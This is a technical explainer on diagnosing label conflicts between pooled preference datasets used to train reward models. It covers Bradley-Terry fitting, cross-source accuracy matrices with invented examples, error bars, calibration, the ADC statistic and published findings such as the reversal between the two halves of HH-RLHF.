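# Diagnosing label conflict between sources in pooled preference data

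## Preference pairs, pooled sources and what counts as a conflict

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use human judgements to steer how a large language model answers. They show an annotator a prompt and two candidate responses, record which response the annotator prefers, and repeat this many thousands of times. They use these records to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Many developers pool several collections of judgements, and the preferences in them can conflict. For example, annotators in one collection may favour a frank answer where annotators in another favour a refusal. Diagnosing such a conflict means measuring how far the preferences differ between collections, finding the prompts and responses on which they differ, and working out whether the cause is error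 or a different standard.

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label marking the preferred one. A source is one dataset of such pairs, with its own prompts, responses, annotators and instructions. A pool is a training set that mixes several sources.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to get scores out of comparisons is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It ties the chance that response y beats response y′ on prompt x to the difference between their scores:

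P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives to y. A score gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1.10 a probability of 0.75, and a gap of 2.20 a probability of 0.90. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For a single pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the Bradley-Terry loss is

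loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

and training minimises its sum over all the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on score differences. Only the differences matter. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out, adding a constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. So a score of 4 from one reward model and a score of 2 from another cannot be compared, though the signs of their gaps on the same pair can.

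Developers usually test a reward model on pairs held out of training. Accuracy is the share of these pairs on which the preferred response gets the higher score. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for its benchmark results. Random guessing yields 50%. Accuracy measures agreement with whoever labelled the test pairs, not correctness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts preference labels with those of a mathematical dataset, noting that preference annotators judge under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

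### Why developers pool, and how sources differ

A single open dataset rarely covers everything that a reward model has to score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, suspected that open reward models were brittle mainly because their training sets were narrow, synthetically labelled or poorly checked. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained on the 26 million left after curation. Chen and colleagues built a smaller, more recent pool of about 109,000 pairs from four public sources. One covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, and another contains judgements by professional annotators. The third pairs correct steps of a mathematical solution with faulty ones. The fourth was made by planting bugs in working programs and pairing each broken version with a corrected one. "Better" therefore has several meanings in that pool, but the training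 loss has the same form for every pair.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the process behind any preference dataset as a product of three parts:

P(x, y, y′, label) = P(x) · P(y, y′ | x) · P(label | x, y, y′)

P(x) is the prompt distribution, which describes what people ask. P(y, y′ | x) is the response distribution, which depends on the models or people that wrote the candidates and on how the developer sampled them. The last factor is the labelling rule, the probability that the source's annotators prefer one response to the other, given the prompt and both responses.

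Two sources can differ in any of these. For example, *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a pool of 82,000 pairs that includes HelpSteer2, a general set with human ratings; OffsetBias, whose rejected responses look polished but contain errors; WildGuardMix, a safety set built around adversarial prompts; and Magpie Ultra, which is wholly synthetic.

| Component | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) | Who wrote the responses | Who judged |
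| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | 21 | 690 | Humans and six language models | Humans |
| OffsetBias | 69 | 222 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 164 | 350 | Eight language models | Humans |
| Magpie Ultra | 77 | 670 | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM, another reward model |

Everything varies at once here, but Movva and colleagues describe a cleaner case, in which annotators for two datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's developers sampled responses independently from 21 language models, and the two candidates tend to differ in style, tone and whether they engage with the question at all. Community Alignment's developers asked one model for four candidates with diverse values, and these differ in content, such as luxury or budget travel. A pair can reveal a preference only about something on which its two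 responses differ. A reward model can therefore learn much about refusals from PRISM but little from Community Alignment, whatever the annotators think of refusals.

### One pair, four terms

The worked examples use three invented sources. Source A contains everyday questions, and its instructions require annotators to prefer a direct answer unless the user states an intention to hurt someone. Source B contains similar questions, but its instructions require annotators to prefer a refusal whenever an answer could help someone cause harm. Source C uses A's instructions word for word, but its prompts come from testers the developer hired to write openly malicious requests.

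In one example pair, a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The first response explains that bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas when mixed. The second declines to discuss toxic gases. A's annotators choose the direct answer and B's choose the refusal.

A label conflict occurs when two sources give opposite labels to the same comparison, or to an equivalent one, such as the same question in slightly different words. The term describes the data and does not imply a particular cause.

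One possible cause is label noise, meaning labels that mistakenly depart from the source's own criterion. Suppose a tired annotator working on B misreads the question and picks the direct answer. B's instructions call for the refusal, so the label is noise in B, even though it matches A's criterion. Another possible cause is a criteria difference, a systematic difference in what two sources count as the better response. In that case, annotators at A and B disagree even when they all read carefully and follow their instructions, so hiring more annotators or giving them more time would not help.

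Disagreement within a source need not be noise either. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists fatigue, ambiguity, expertise and disagreement about values among the things that shape preference labels. Two careful annotators at A may differ over whether a bitter remark about a neighbour amounts to a stated intention to hurt, without either making a mistake. The labelling rule therefore gives a probability for each label rather than a single fixed label.

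Source C does not conflict with A. The two differ only by an input shift, meaning that the prompts or responses differ but the labelling rule stays the same. Refusals win most of C's pairs and lose most of A's, so a comparison of win rates would wrongly suggest that the annotators hold opposite standards. But if A's annotators saw a prompt from C, in which the user asks for the same two chemicals in order to poison someone, they too would choose the refusal. Developers build such contrasts on purpose. When Liu and colleagues turned WildGuardMix into preference pairs, they marked refusals as preferred on harmful prompts and as rejected on benign ones. The 74,086-pair pool in *RM-OPD* (2026) likewise combines pairs about harmful requests with examples that discourage needless refusal. A single reward model can learn both patterns because it can use the prompt to distinguish them.

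Statisticians call input shift "covariate shift", which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines as a change in the inputs while the probability of a label given the input stays fixed. A pure criteria difference corresponds to "concept shift", in which the label probabilities change while the inputs stay fixed. Datasets that different teams built separately seldom differ in only one of these ways. Movva and colleagues found that voters on the chatbot-comparison site LMArena tend to mark refusals down, while annotators of the HH-RLHF dataset favour deflecting unethical requests, but the two groups were also reading different prompts.

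### What one reward model learns from opposite labels

Suppose that the pool contains 400 labels on the cleaning-products pair: 300 from A, all for the direct answer, and 100 from B, all for the refusal. The reward model's input is the prompt and a response. The name of the source is not part of it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, because it affects the labels but never reaches the model. Whatever the model learns about this pair therefore has to fit into one number, the score gap

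d = r(x, direct answer) − r(x, refusal)

Each of A's labels adds −log σ(d) to the loss, and each of B's adds −log σ(−d). The total is

L(d) = −300 log σ(d) − 100 log σ(−d)

The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and σ(−d) equals 1 − σ(d), so

L′(d) = −300 (1 − σ(d)) + 100 σ(d) = 400 σ(d) − 300

The first derivative is zero when σ(d) = 300/400 = 0.75, so the gap is d = log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.10. The second derivative, 400 σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum. In general, n labels one way and m the other give a fitted probability of n/(n + m) and a gap of log(n/m).

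With 200 labels on each side, the gap is log 1, which is zero. The reward model then gives the frank answer and the refusal the same score, as it would if annotators couldn't choose between them, even though every annotator had a firm view. With A's labels alone, no finite gap minimises the loss. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, until regularisation or the end of training stops the growth. B's labels alone push the gap just as far in the other direction.

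So the pooled model matches neither source. It scores the direct answer higher, so it is right on all of A's labels and wrong on all of B's, with 75% accuracy on the pair. Its average loss is 0.29 on A's labels and 1.39 on B's. Which response scores higher depends only on which source contributed more labels. If B had contributed 300 labels and A 100, the gap would be −1.10 and the refusal would score higher.

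The next stage of training can magnify a gap of 1.10, turning a three-to-one split among labels into near-unanimity in the model's behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the language model that results from ideal optimisation against a reward model. The formula multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how hard training pushes towards high reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. For the cleaning-products pair, the odds of the direct answer against the refusal grow by a factor of 3^β, which is 3 when β is 1 and 243 when β is 5.

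The derivation lets d take any value, but in a real reward model d is constrained, because the same network scores every prompt and the gap on one pair moves with the gaps on others. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, in general, the Bradley-Terry loss is, apart from a constant, an average distance (a Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the observed label frequency and the fitted probability, weighted by how often each comparison occurs. If some set of scores can reproduce all the frequencies, a model able to represent those scores will fit them exactly at the minimum; otherwise training settles on the closest compromise. The example also matters for datasets with only one label per pair, because a network tends to score similar texts alike. Four hundred labels on near-equivalent questions about dangerous mixtures therefore have much the same effect as 400 on a single question.

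### The same gap from noise

The same counts can also come from errors within a single source. In this case, all 400 labels come from A, whose annotators agree that the direct answer is better but pick the wrong button a quarter of the time. The total loss is again −300 log σ(d) − 100 log σ(−d), so the fitted probability is still 0.75 and the gap is still log 3. Accuracy on the recorded labels is also still 75%, but here it is a noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model can reach on a test set whose labels contain errors, so it isn't evidence against the model. With two sources, a model given the source's name could have reached 100%.

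Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) state this ambiguity as a theorem in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* They describe annotators' views of a pair with three quantities. The first is the average preference, counting a vote for one response as +1 and for the other as −1. The second, τ, is the variance of individual annotators' average votes, so it measures lasting disagreement between people and excludes each person's wavering. The third, α, is how often annotators have no strict preference but must choose anyway, in which case they pick either response with equal probability. Labels without annotator identities determine the average preference but are consistent with a range of values for τ and α. For the cleaning-products pair, the average is 0.5, which fits at least three quite different situations.

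| How the labels arise | τ | α | Chance of a label for the direct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone favours the direct answer and errs a quarter of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three quarters follow A's criterion, one quarter B's | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Half favour the direct answer, half see no difference and guess | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

More data of the same kind does not help. Saravanan and colleagues also show that if two situations agree in the last column, any test based only on such labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

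The choice of remedy depends on whether the conflicting labels are mistakes or deliberate judgments. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual approach treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one common truth, which would justify removing the minority labels. Chen and colleagues had a language model judge the pairs in their pool and dropped those where its judgment contradicted the label. This kind of filter removes mistaken labels, but if it were applied to A and B with a judge that rates refusals as A does, it would also delete B's 100 careful labels.

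A developer who assembled the pool has a record of which source each pair came from, which the loss does not use. With it, the developer can see that the 300 labels all came from A and the 100 all came from B. That alone would not prove that the sources used different criteria, because a loading script that swapped B's preferred and rejected columns would produce the same pattern.

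## How to build a cross-source accuracy matrix

A developer who knows which source each pair came from can train one reward model per source and test each model on held-out pairs from every source. The accuracies form a cross-source accuracy matrix, with one row per training source and one column per test source. Cells on the diagonal show how well a model predicts labels from its own source, and the other cells show how well it predicts labels from another source. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses this design, testing on the training source to check whether the model learned that source's preferences, and on other sources to check whether what it learned is still useful when the prompts, response style or quirks of the dataset change.

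The accuracies also depend on dataset size, training settings and leaked test pairs, which are unrelated to preferences. Most of the procedure controls for these factors.

### Splitting and trimming the sources

The developer first divides each source into training, validation and test sets, keeping all pairs with the same prompt in the same set. This takes little extra work and matters because many sources hold several pairs per prompt. Four responses to one prompt, for example, give six pairs. If pairs are split at random, a response that won in training can appear again in the test set, and the model can get test pairs right by memorization. This raises same-source accuracy, on the matrix's diagonal, but not cross-source accuracy, so the sources look less compatible than they are.

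Next, the developer removes from every training set any prompt that appears, exactly or nearly, in any test set. With three sources, there are nine train-test combinations to check. Public datasets often borrow from each other. For example, *Hummer* (Wu, Jiang et al., 2024) builds its dataset from UltraFeedback, so a matrix containing both could test a model on pairs from its own training set. This overlap inflates transfer if the shared pairs have the same labels, but if the labels are opposite, it drives accuracy below 50% and exaggerates the conflict. Deleting from the training sets keeps the test sets identical for every row. The deleted pairs are worth saving because shared pairs are the most direct evidence of label conflict.

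Leaks can also come through the base model, the pretrained language model from which the reward model starts. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, note that one of their base models, Llama2-7B-chat, had already been preference-trained on part of HH-RLHF. If the matrix includes HH-RLHF, its reward models should start from a different base model.

Training sizes need to match too, or a row may look weak only because its source is small. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) resampled five sources, which ranged from 17,106 to 92,858 training pairs, to 40,000 pairs each. Pairs from the smallest source therefore appeared more than twice on average, while the largest source lost over half of its pairs. They report that this made little difference in early experiments, but repeating pairs equalises the number of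 training steps, not the amount of information. Cutting every source to the size of the smallest is cleaner, though it discards data.

Training on the same number of pairs from each source can still make the comparison uneven, because some sources contain more information per pair. Shen and colleagues found that reward models reached 95% of their full accuracy on HH-RLHF with 10–25% of the data, depending on the model, but needed at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. A second set of runs with half as many pairs shows which cells in the matrix still change with the amount of training data.

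### Training and testing

All rows should start from the same base model. Otherwise, a difference between rows could come from the base models rather than the sources. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) reports accuracy on six datasets with several base models. On HH-RLHF, accuracy was 58.9% with Pythia-410M, a small model, and 71.7% with Llama-7B-chat. On SHP, which records preferences between Reddit replies, it was 68.3% and 72.4%. Accuracy was about nine points higher on SHP than on HH-RLHF with the small model, but less than one point higher with the large one. Findings from a single base model may hold only for that model, so a second one is the first thing to add if the budget allows.

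The learning rate, batch size, number of passes and maximum text length should also stay fixed. Zeng and colleagues cut inputs at 512 tokens, which would remove the end of a typical response in HelpSteer2, where the average is 690. Accuracy on such a source could fall because the passage that decided the preference was cut off. Any tuning should use validation pairs from the training source alone, as in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, which keeps all test-domain examples out of training and tuning. Otherwise the cell measures adaptation to the test source as well as transfer.

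The developer then trains one reward model per source and repeats each run with several random seeds, which set the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the scoring layer. Pukdee and colleagues used five seeds in a small experiment and report standard errors of 0.1 to 0.5 points, which implies that single runs varied by roughly 0.3 to 1.2 points. With only one seed per source, a developer could mistake this variation for a difference between sources.

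Finally, every model scores both responses in every test pair of every source. It helps to store the score gap for each pair, not just whether the model was right, because you can then compute all the statistics below without running the models again.

### The extra rows

A row for the base model with a randomly initialised scoring layer gives the accuracy before any preference training. It requires only a test run, and the accuracy should be near 50%.

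A row for the pooled model shows whether one model can fit all the sources. Averaging the scores of the single-source models is a poor substitute for training on the pool. With Llama2-7B as the base, Zeng and colleagues got 58.2% accuracy across their five sources by averaging and 70.1% by training on the pool. They interpret the lower figure as a sign of conflicting preferences, but mismatched score scales could also produce it, because the model with the largest score gaps dominates an average.

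Rows that leave one source out of the pool show whether that source helps or hurts accuracy on the others. Without these rows, a poor pooled result cannot be traced to any one source. They also take the most compute. Three sources require three single-source models, one pooled model and three models with a source left out, which makes 35 runs with five seeds each, and ten sources require 105 runs.

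### Reading the matrix for A, B and C

The table gives invented results for the three example sources, in per cent, with 2,000 test pairs in each column.

| Trained on | Test A | Test B | Test C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 72 | 66 | 41 |
| B | 65 | 70 | 52 |
| C | 43 | 51 | 69 |
| Nothing (untrained base) | 51 | 49 | 50 |
| A, B and C | 70 | 67 | 68 |
| B and C | 65 | 70 | 69 |
| A and C | 72 | 66 | 69 |
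| A and B | 70 | 68 | 46 |

Each diagonal cell is the highest among the single-source rows of its column. This is the usual pattern, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports it for most columns of a matrix of three public datasets. A diagonal cell that is lower than another single-source cell in its column is worth checking, because the source may be too small or too noisy for a model to learn its preferences.

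Raw accuracies are hard to compare across columns, because some sources are harder to predict than others. Dividing by what the test source's own model achieves puts them on one scale:

transfer from i to j = (accuracy of model i on source j − 50) / (accuracy of model j on source j − 50)

A value of 1 means that model i does as well as the source's own model, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it tends to pick the rejected response. For A to B, the result is (66 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0.80.

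| Trained on | Test A | Test B | Test C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.47 |
| B | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| C | −0.32 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

A and B transfer well in both directions. A's model is only 41% accurate on C, which is below chance, so flipping all its predictions would make it 59% accurate. B and C share almost no signal, with an accuracy of 52%. The 41% result is more informative about C than the 52% result, even though it is lower.

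The diagonal stands in here for the noise ceiling, which takes separate work to estimate, and an error in a diagonal entry affects every score in its column. If a leaky split had raised B's diagonal from 70 to 75, transfer from A to B would have come out at 0.64. A low diagonal distorts the scores more. If C's own model had reached only 55%, the same 41% would have given −1.8.

The lower rows of the first table show that A and B lower each other's accuracy in the pool, even though they transfer well to each other. Leaving B out raises accuracy on A from 70 to 72, and leaving A out raises accuracy on B from 67 to 70. Although C reverses A when each trains alone, it fits into the pool with little loss: leaving it out does not change accuracy on A and adds one point on B. These results count against pooling A and B and dropping C, which the transfer results alone would suggest.

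An average over a whole test set can hide a reversal on part of it. Suppose a tenth of B's pairs concern questions like the one about cleaning products, where A's and B's instructions conflict. If A's model gets 70% right on the rest of B and 30% on that tenth, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66%, the figure in the table. Two sources can therefore still conflict when the accuracy in their cell is high. Low accuracy also doesn't prove that their labelling rules differ, since A and C have the same instructions.

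A loading error is the first explanation to rule out for a low cell. If a script had swapped B's preferred and rejected columns, B's diagonal would still be 70, because the training and test labels would both be backwards, but A to B would be 34 and B to A would be 35. Reading a few dozen pairs from each source is enough to catch this.

### Sampling error

Test pairs are a sample, and a different sample would give a different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for language-model tests, and they carry over to reward models. For an accuracy p, written as a fraction, on n independent pairs:

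standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 1.1 points with 2,000 pairs and 1.6 points with 900. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. The interval for the accuracy of B's model on C is therefore about 50% to 54%, so the model may have learned nothing useful for C. The interval for A's model on C is 39% to 43%, well below chance.

An untrained model's accuracy can differ from 50% by more than sampling error. Zeng and colleagues' untrained Pythia-2.8B got 54.6% on one set of about 2,350 pairs and 46.8% on another of about 2,300, roughly four and three standard errors from 50%. A random scoring layer probably responds to something in the text, such as length. A cell of 52% should therefore be compared with the untrained model's accuracy on the same test set as well as with 50%. Averaging the untrained row over several random scoring layers makes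 that baseline less noisy.

The formula also assumes that pairs are independent, but pairs with the same prompt are not. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds the product of the deviations from the mean for every two items in the same group. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. If a source has 2,000 test pairs spread evenly over 500 prompts, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error at 60% accuracy rises from 1.1 points to 1.5.

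To compare two models on one test set, the developer should look at them pair by pair. On source B, A's model gets 1,320 of 2,000 pairs right and B's model gets 1,400. Suppose that only B's model is right on 240 pairs and only A's model on 160. They agree on the rest, which say nothing about which is better. Score each pair +1 if only B's model is right, −1 if only A's is, and 0 otherwise. The mean is 80/2,000, or 4 points, and

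standard error of the difference = √((400/2,000 − 0.04²) / 2,000) = 1.0 point

The difference is four standard errors from zero. Treating the two accuracies as independent would have given a standard error of 1.5 points and put the difference only 2.7 standard errors from zero.

Miller calls pairing a free gain in precision because two models tend to miss the same questions, but models trained on conflicting sources may not. If A's model tends to be right where C's is wrong, their results are negatively correlated, and the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one but still the correct one to use.

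Miller's sample-size formula shows how big a test set has to be. A reward model gives the same score every time, so the terms for random variation in answers drop out. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% level, the formula becomes approximately

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

where d is the share of pairs on which exactly one of the two models is right. With d at 0.2, as in the example, a 3-point difference needs about 1,740 pairs. A test set of 900 can reliably detect only differences of about 4.2 points.

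Eight rows allow 28 pairwise comparisons in each column, or 84 across the three columns, and about four would pass a 5% test even if no real differences existed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every pairwise comparison, including those a user might not have planned to report. One of its methods, Holm's, tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/84, the next against 0.05/83, and stops at the first failure. To check first whether any rows in a column differ, a developer can use a repeated-measures analysis of variance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that with only two models, the statistic from this analysis is the square of the paired test's statistic.

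None of these errors includes variation between training runs. The simplest way to account for it is to average each pair's result over the seeds before running the paired test, and to report the spread between seeds alongside the test result.

### Log loss and calibration error

Accuracy treats all wrong pairs the same, however far the rejected response scores above the chosen one. Log loss, which is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over the test pairs, increases with that gap. A model that gives both responses the same score gets a loss of 0.69 on every pair. The loss is 0.74 if the rejected response scores higher by 0.1, and 3.05 if it scores higher by 3. Two models with 41% accuracy on C can therefore differ greatly in how much harm they would do in training.

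Log loss also has the theoretical advantage that you can compare two rows in the same column without knowing the noise ceiling. Pukdee and colleagues split the training loss into a constant, which depends on how unpredictable the labels are, and a distance from the labelling rule. The same split applies to a test set. Within a column, the constant is the same for every row, so subtracting one row's log loss from another's cancels it.

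Accuracy can miss the effects of label noise. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the dataset and base model, but their predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5.

Calibration error measures whether those probabilities can be taken at face value. Among pairs where a well-calibrated model gives one response a 70% chance of winning, that response wins about 70% of the time. To measure this, the developer sorts the predictions into bins by probability and computes

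ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

ECE stands for expected calibration error. Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, and N is the total number of predictions. The term conf(Bₘ) is the average predicted probability in the bin, and acc(Bₘ) is the share of those predictions that came true. Zeng and colleagues used ten equal-width bins.

Shen and colleagues explain that preference datasets list the preferred response first, which distorts calibration error when it is computed from the model's probability that the first response wins. Whenever that probability exceeds 0.5, the model is right by definition, so every bin above 0.5 has an accuracy of 100%, and only a perfect and fully certain model could have an error of zero. They fix this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, and recording whether the first response was the preferred one. Using the probability of whichever response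 scores higher gives the same overall error.

For A's model on C, suppose that this probability averages 0.60 on 1,200 pairs, of which the model gets 45% right, and 0.80 on the other 800, of which it gets 35% right. Overall accuracy is 41%, as in the table, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.27. The model is also wrong more often where its score gaps are larger, which one would expect from a reversal but not if its scores were merely uninformative about C's labels. A low calibration error counts in a model's favour only if its accuracy is also good. B's model could have a calibration error near zero on C if its probabilities all stayed close to 0.5, but it would still be useless there. Shen and colleagues point out that always predicting the average label gives zero calibration error. In their noise experiment on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the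 error from 0.183 to 0.086.

In the pooled row, calibration error can reveal damage that does not show up in accuracy. Zeng and colleagues' pooled Llama2-7B model averaged 70.1% accuracy, slightly above the 69.3% that the single-source models averaged on their own sources, but its calibration error was 0.057, compared with 0.033 for the single-source models.

The effect on the language model trained afterwards is less certain. Zeng and colleagues compared two pooled reward models with almost equal accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness but calibration errors of 0.028 and 0.014. They used each to pick the best of four responses, then trained a language model further on those picks. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the results from the better-calibrated reward model in 45% of comparisons and those from the other in 32%. But the two reward models were trained using different methods, so something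 other than calibration may explain the difference.

### Alignment Dimension Conflict

Wu and colleagues propose a single number for the amount of conflict in a dataset. They divide it into n "alignment dimensions", such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the same calculation works with sources. First they train one reward model on everything and record its accuracy u(s) on each part s. Then they make n copies and train each further on one part. If v(i, s) is the accuracy on part s after extra training on part i, the Alignment Dimension Conflict, or ADC, is

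ADC = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σ_{s≠i} min(v(i, s) − u(s), 0)² / (n − 1) ]

Gains count as zero, and so does any change on part i itself, so the statistic is an average squared drop and its square root is in accuracy points. Wu and colleagues report 85.04 for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 67.23 for UltraFeedback and 11.04 for Hummer, which they designed to have little conflict. The square roots are 9.2, 8.2 and 3.3 points. Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as eight- to tenfold, but the statistics they report for HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are about eight and six times Hummer's.

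For A, B and C, the starting point is the pooled row, with accuracies of 70, 67 and 68. Suppose that extra training has these effects:

| Extra training on | Change on A | Change on B | Change on C | Average squared drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | not counted | −1 | −20 | 200.5 |
| B | −4 | not counted | −10 | 58 |
| C | −20 | −10 | not counted | 250 |

The ADC is (200.5 + 58 + 250) / 3 = 169.5, or 13 points after taking the square root. A and C account for 79% of it, although they follow the same instructions and coexist in the pool, while A and B, whose instructions differ, account for less than 2%. The statistic measures how easily training on one part undoes what the model learned about another. Opposite labels can cause that, but so can ordinary forgetting when the prompts change. Wu and colleagues trained for an initial 1,000 steps and then an extra 4,000, which gave the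 model ample time to forget.

Ignoring gains also prevents random ups and downs from cancelling. If no real change occurs and sampling error has standard deviation s, the expected contribution is s²/2. Wu and colleagues tested on 1,000 pairs per dimension. If two versions of a model differ in correctness on a fifth of those pairs, s is 1.4 points and the expected contribution is about 1, which is negligible compared with 85 but not quite negligible compared with 11.

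ADC is useful for tracking one pool through successive rounds of cleaning, as long as the test sets and training lengths stay fixed. It cannot replace the matrix, because it does not show which sources are involved. It also takes a lot of compute, with each round of extra training on Hummer taking about six hours on four A100 processors.

### Cheaper versions

Using a smaller base model saves compute, but it lowers the diagonal accuracies and so magnifies every error in the normalised values. Based on Qin and colleagues' figures for HH-RLHF, a one-point change in accuracy shifts the normalised value by 0.05 with Llama-7B-chat and by 0.11 with Pythia-410M.

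Leaving the language model untouched saves more compute. The developer runs it once over every prompt and response, stores the resulting vectors (embeddings), and fits only a linear scorer on top. Each row then takes minutes, so extra seeds and leave-one-out rows add little time. Pukdee and colleagues built one column of a matrix this way, using embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. On UltraFeedback test prompts, the scorer trained on UltraFeedback reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for SHP, 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.0% for HH-RLHF. The normalised scores for the three transfers are 0.88, 0.77 and 0.75.

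A linear scorer's weakness shows up mainly in the pooled row. The gap between its scores for two responses depends only on the difference between their embeddings. To reward refusals on malicious prompts and penalise them on everyday ones, it needs embeddings that already encode that combination of prompt and response. A fully trained model can learn the combination, so a linear scorer may fail on a pool of A and C that a full model could handle, making the sources look less compatible than they are. One way to guard against this is to run the whole matrix on embeddings and then train full models for the few cells that look reversed.

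A developer can avoid training by downloading several ready-made reward models and testing each on every source. The rows then no longer represent sources, because each model was trained on its own mixture of data, often from a different base model. That mixture may also include pairs from the test set, an obvious risk with Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on public datasets. If several good models all score below 50% on a source, it is still worth checking whether the source's chosen and rejected columns are swapped.

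Pukdee and colleagues used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model differently, to relabel their test set. Relabeling holds every row to the same standard and removes annotators' accidental errors. But it also discards the source's own labels, which are needed to diagnose conflict, so the column measures agreement with the Skywork model instead.

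## What cross-source tests of existing datasets have found

Developers can compare a new cross-source accuracy matrix with the figures from published tests, in which three results recur. Some reward models score far below 50% on a source they weren't trained on. Most score above 50% but well below the model trained on that source. A pooled model usually loses accuracy on some of its sources, though the loss tends to shrink as base models get larger. The tests from 2022 and 2023 used base models that are now outdated, so they are a better guide to these patterns than to the accuracy a developer should expect now.

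### Reversal in HH-RLHF

The best-known reversal is between the two halves of HH-RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected both halves. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness half, they asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful response. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so the other response is the preferred one in the preference pair.

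Bai and colleagues trained reward models with up to 52 billion parameters on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, and the harmlessness share varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained on only one type of data did significantly worse than chance on the other.

They plotted these accuracies but did not tabulate them. A year later, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) published a full matrix of exact figures for five sources in *On Diverse Preferences for Large Language Model Alignment*, an earlier version of their paper on diversified preferences. Two of the sources are the halves of HH-RLHF. The others are OASST1, which contains conversations from the OpenAssistant project; WebGPT, which compares answers that a model wrote with the help of a web browser; and Summarize, which compares summaries. Zeng and colleagues drew 17,106 training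 pairs from each source, the number in the smallest, and used Pythia-1.4B as the base model. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Trained on | Helpful | Harmless | OASST1 | WebGPT | Summarize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | 66.8 | 35.9 | 62.9 | 60.1 | 53.3 |
| Harmless | 35.7 | 67.2 | 43.1 | 38.4 | 47.2 |
| OASST1 | 59.1 | 43.3 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 55.8 |
| WebGPT | 61.0 | 41.1 | 64.0 | 67.4 | 49.1 |
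| Summarize | 60.1 | 42.6 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 58.4 |
| All five | 57.1 | 52.6 | 66.3 | 66.2 | 58.3 |

The helpfulness model scores 35.9% on the harmless half, about 14 standard errors below 50%. Normalised transfer is −0.82 in one direction and −0.86 in the other, much more negative than the −0.47 and −0.32 for the invented sources A and C.

The harmless half also conflicts with the rest of the pool. The OASST1, WebGPT and Summarize models all score between 41% and 43% on it, and the model trained on it scores below 50% on all four other sources. As with A and C, the cause may be the hostile prompts rather than opposite standards.

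The untrained model's accuracies would normally show how much of a reversal existed before training, but here they are unreliable. The earlier version of the paper reports accuracies for an untrained Pythia-1.4B, including 47.2% on the harmless half, and the later version reports identical figures on all five sources for an untrained LLaMa2-7B. At least one of those rows is probably a copying error.

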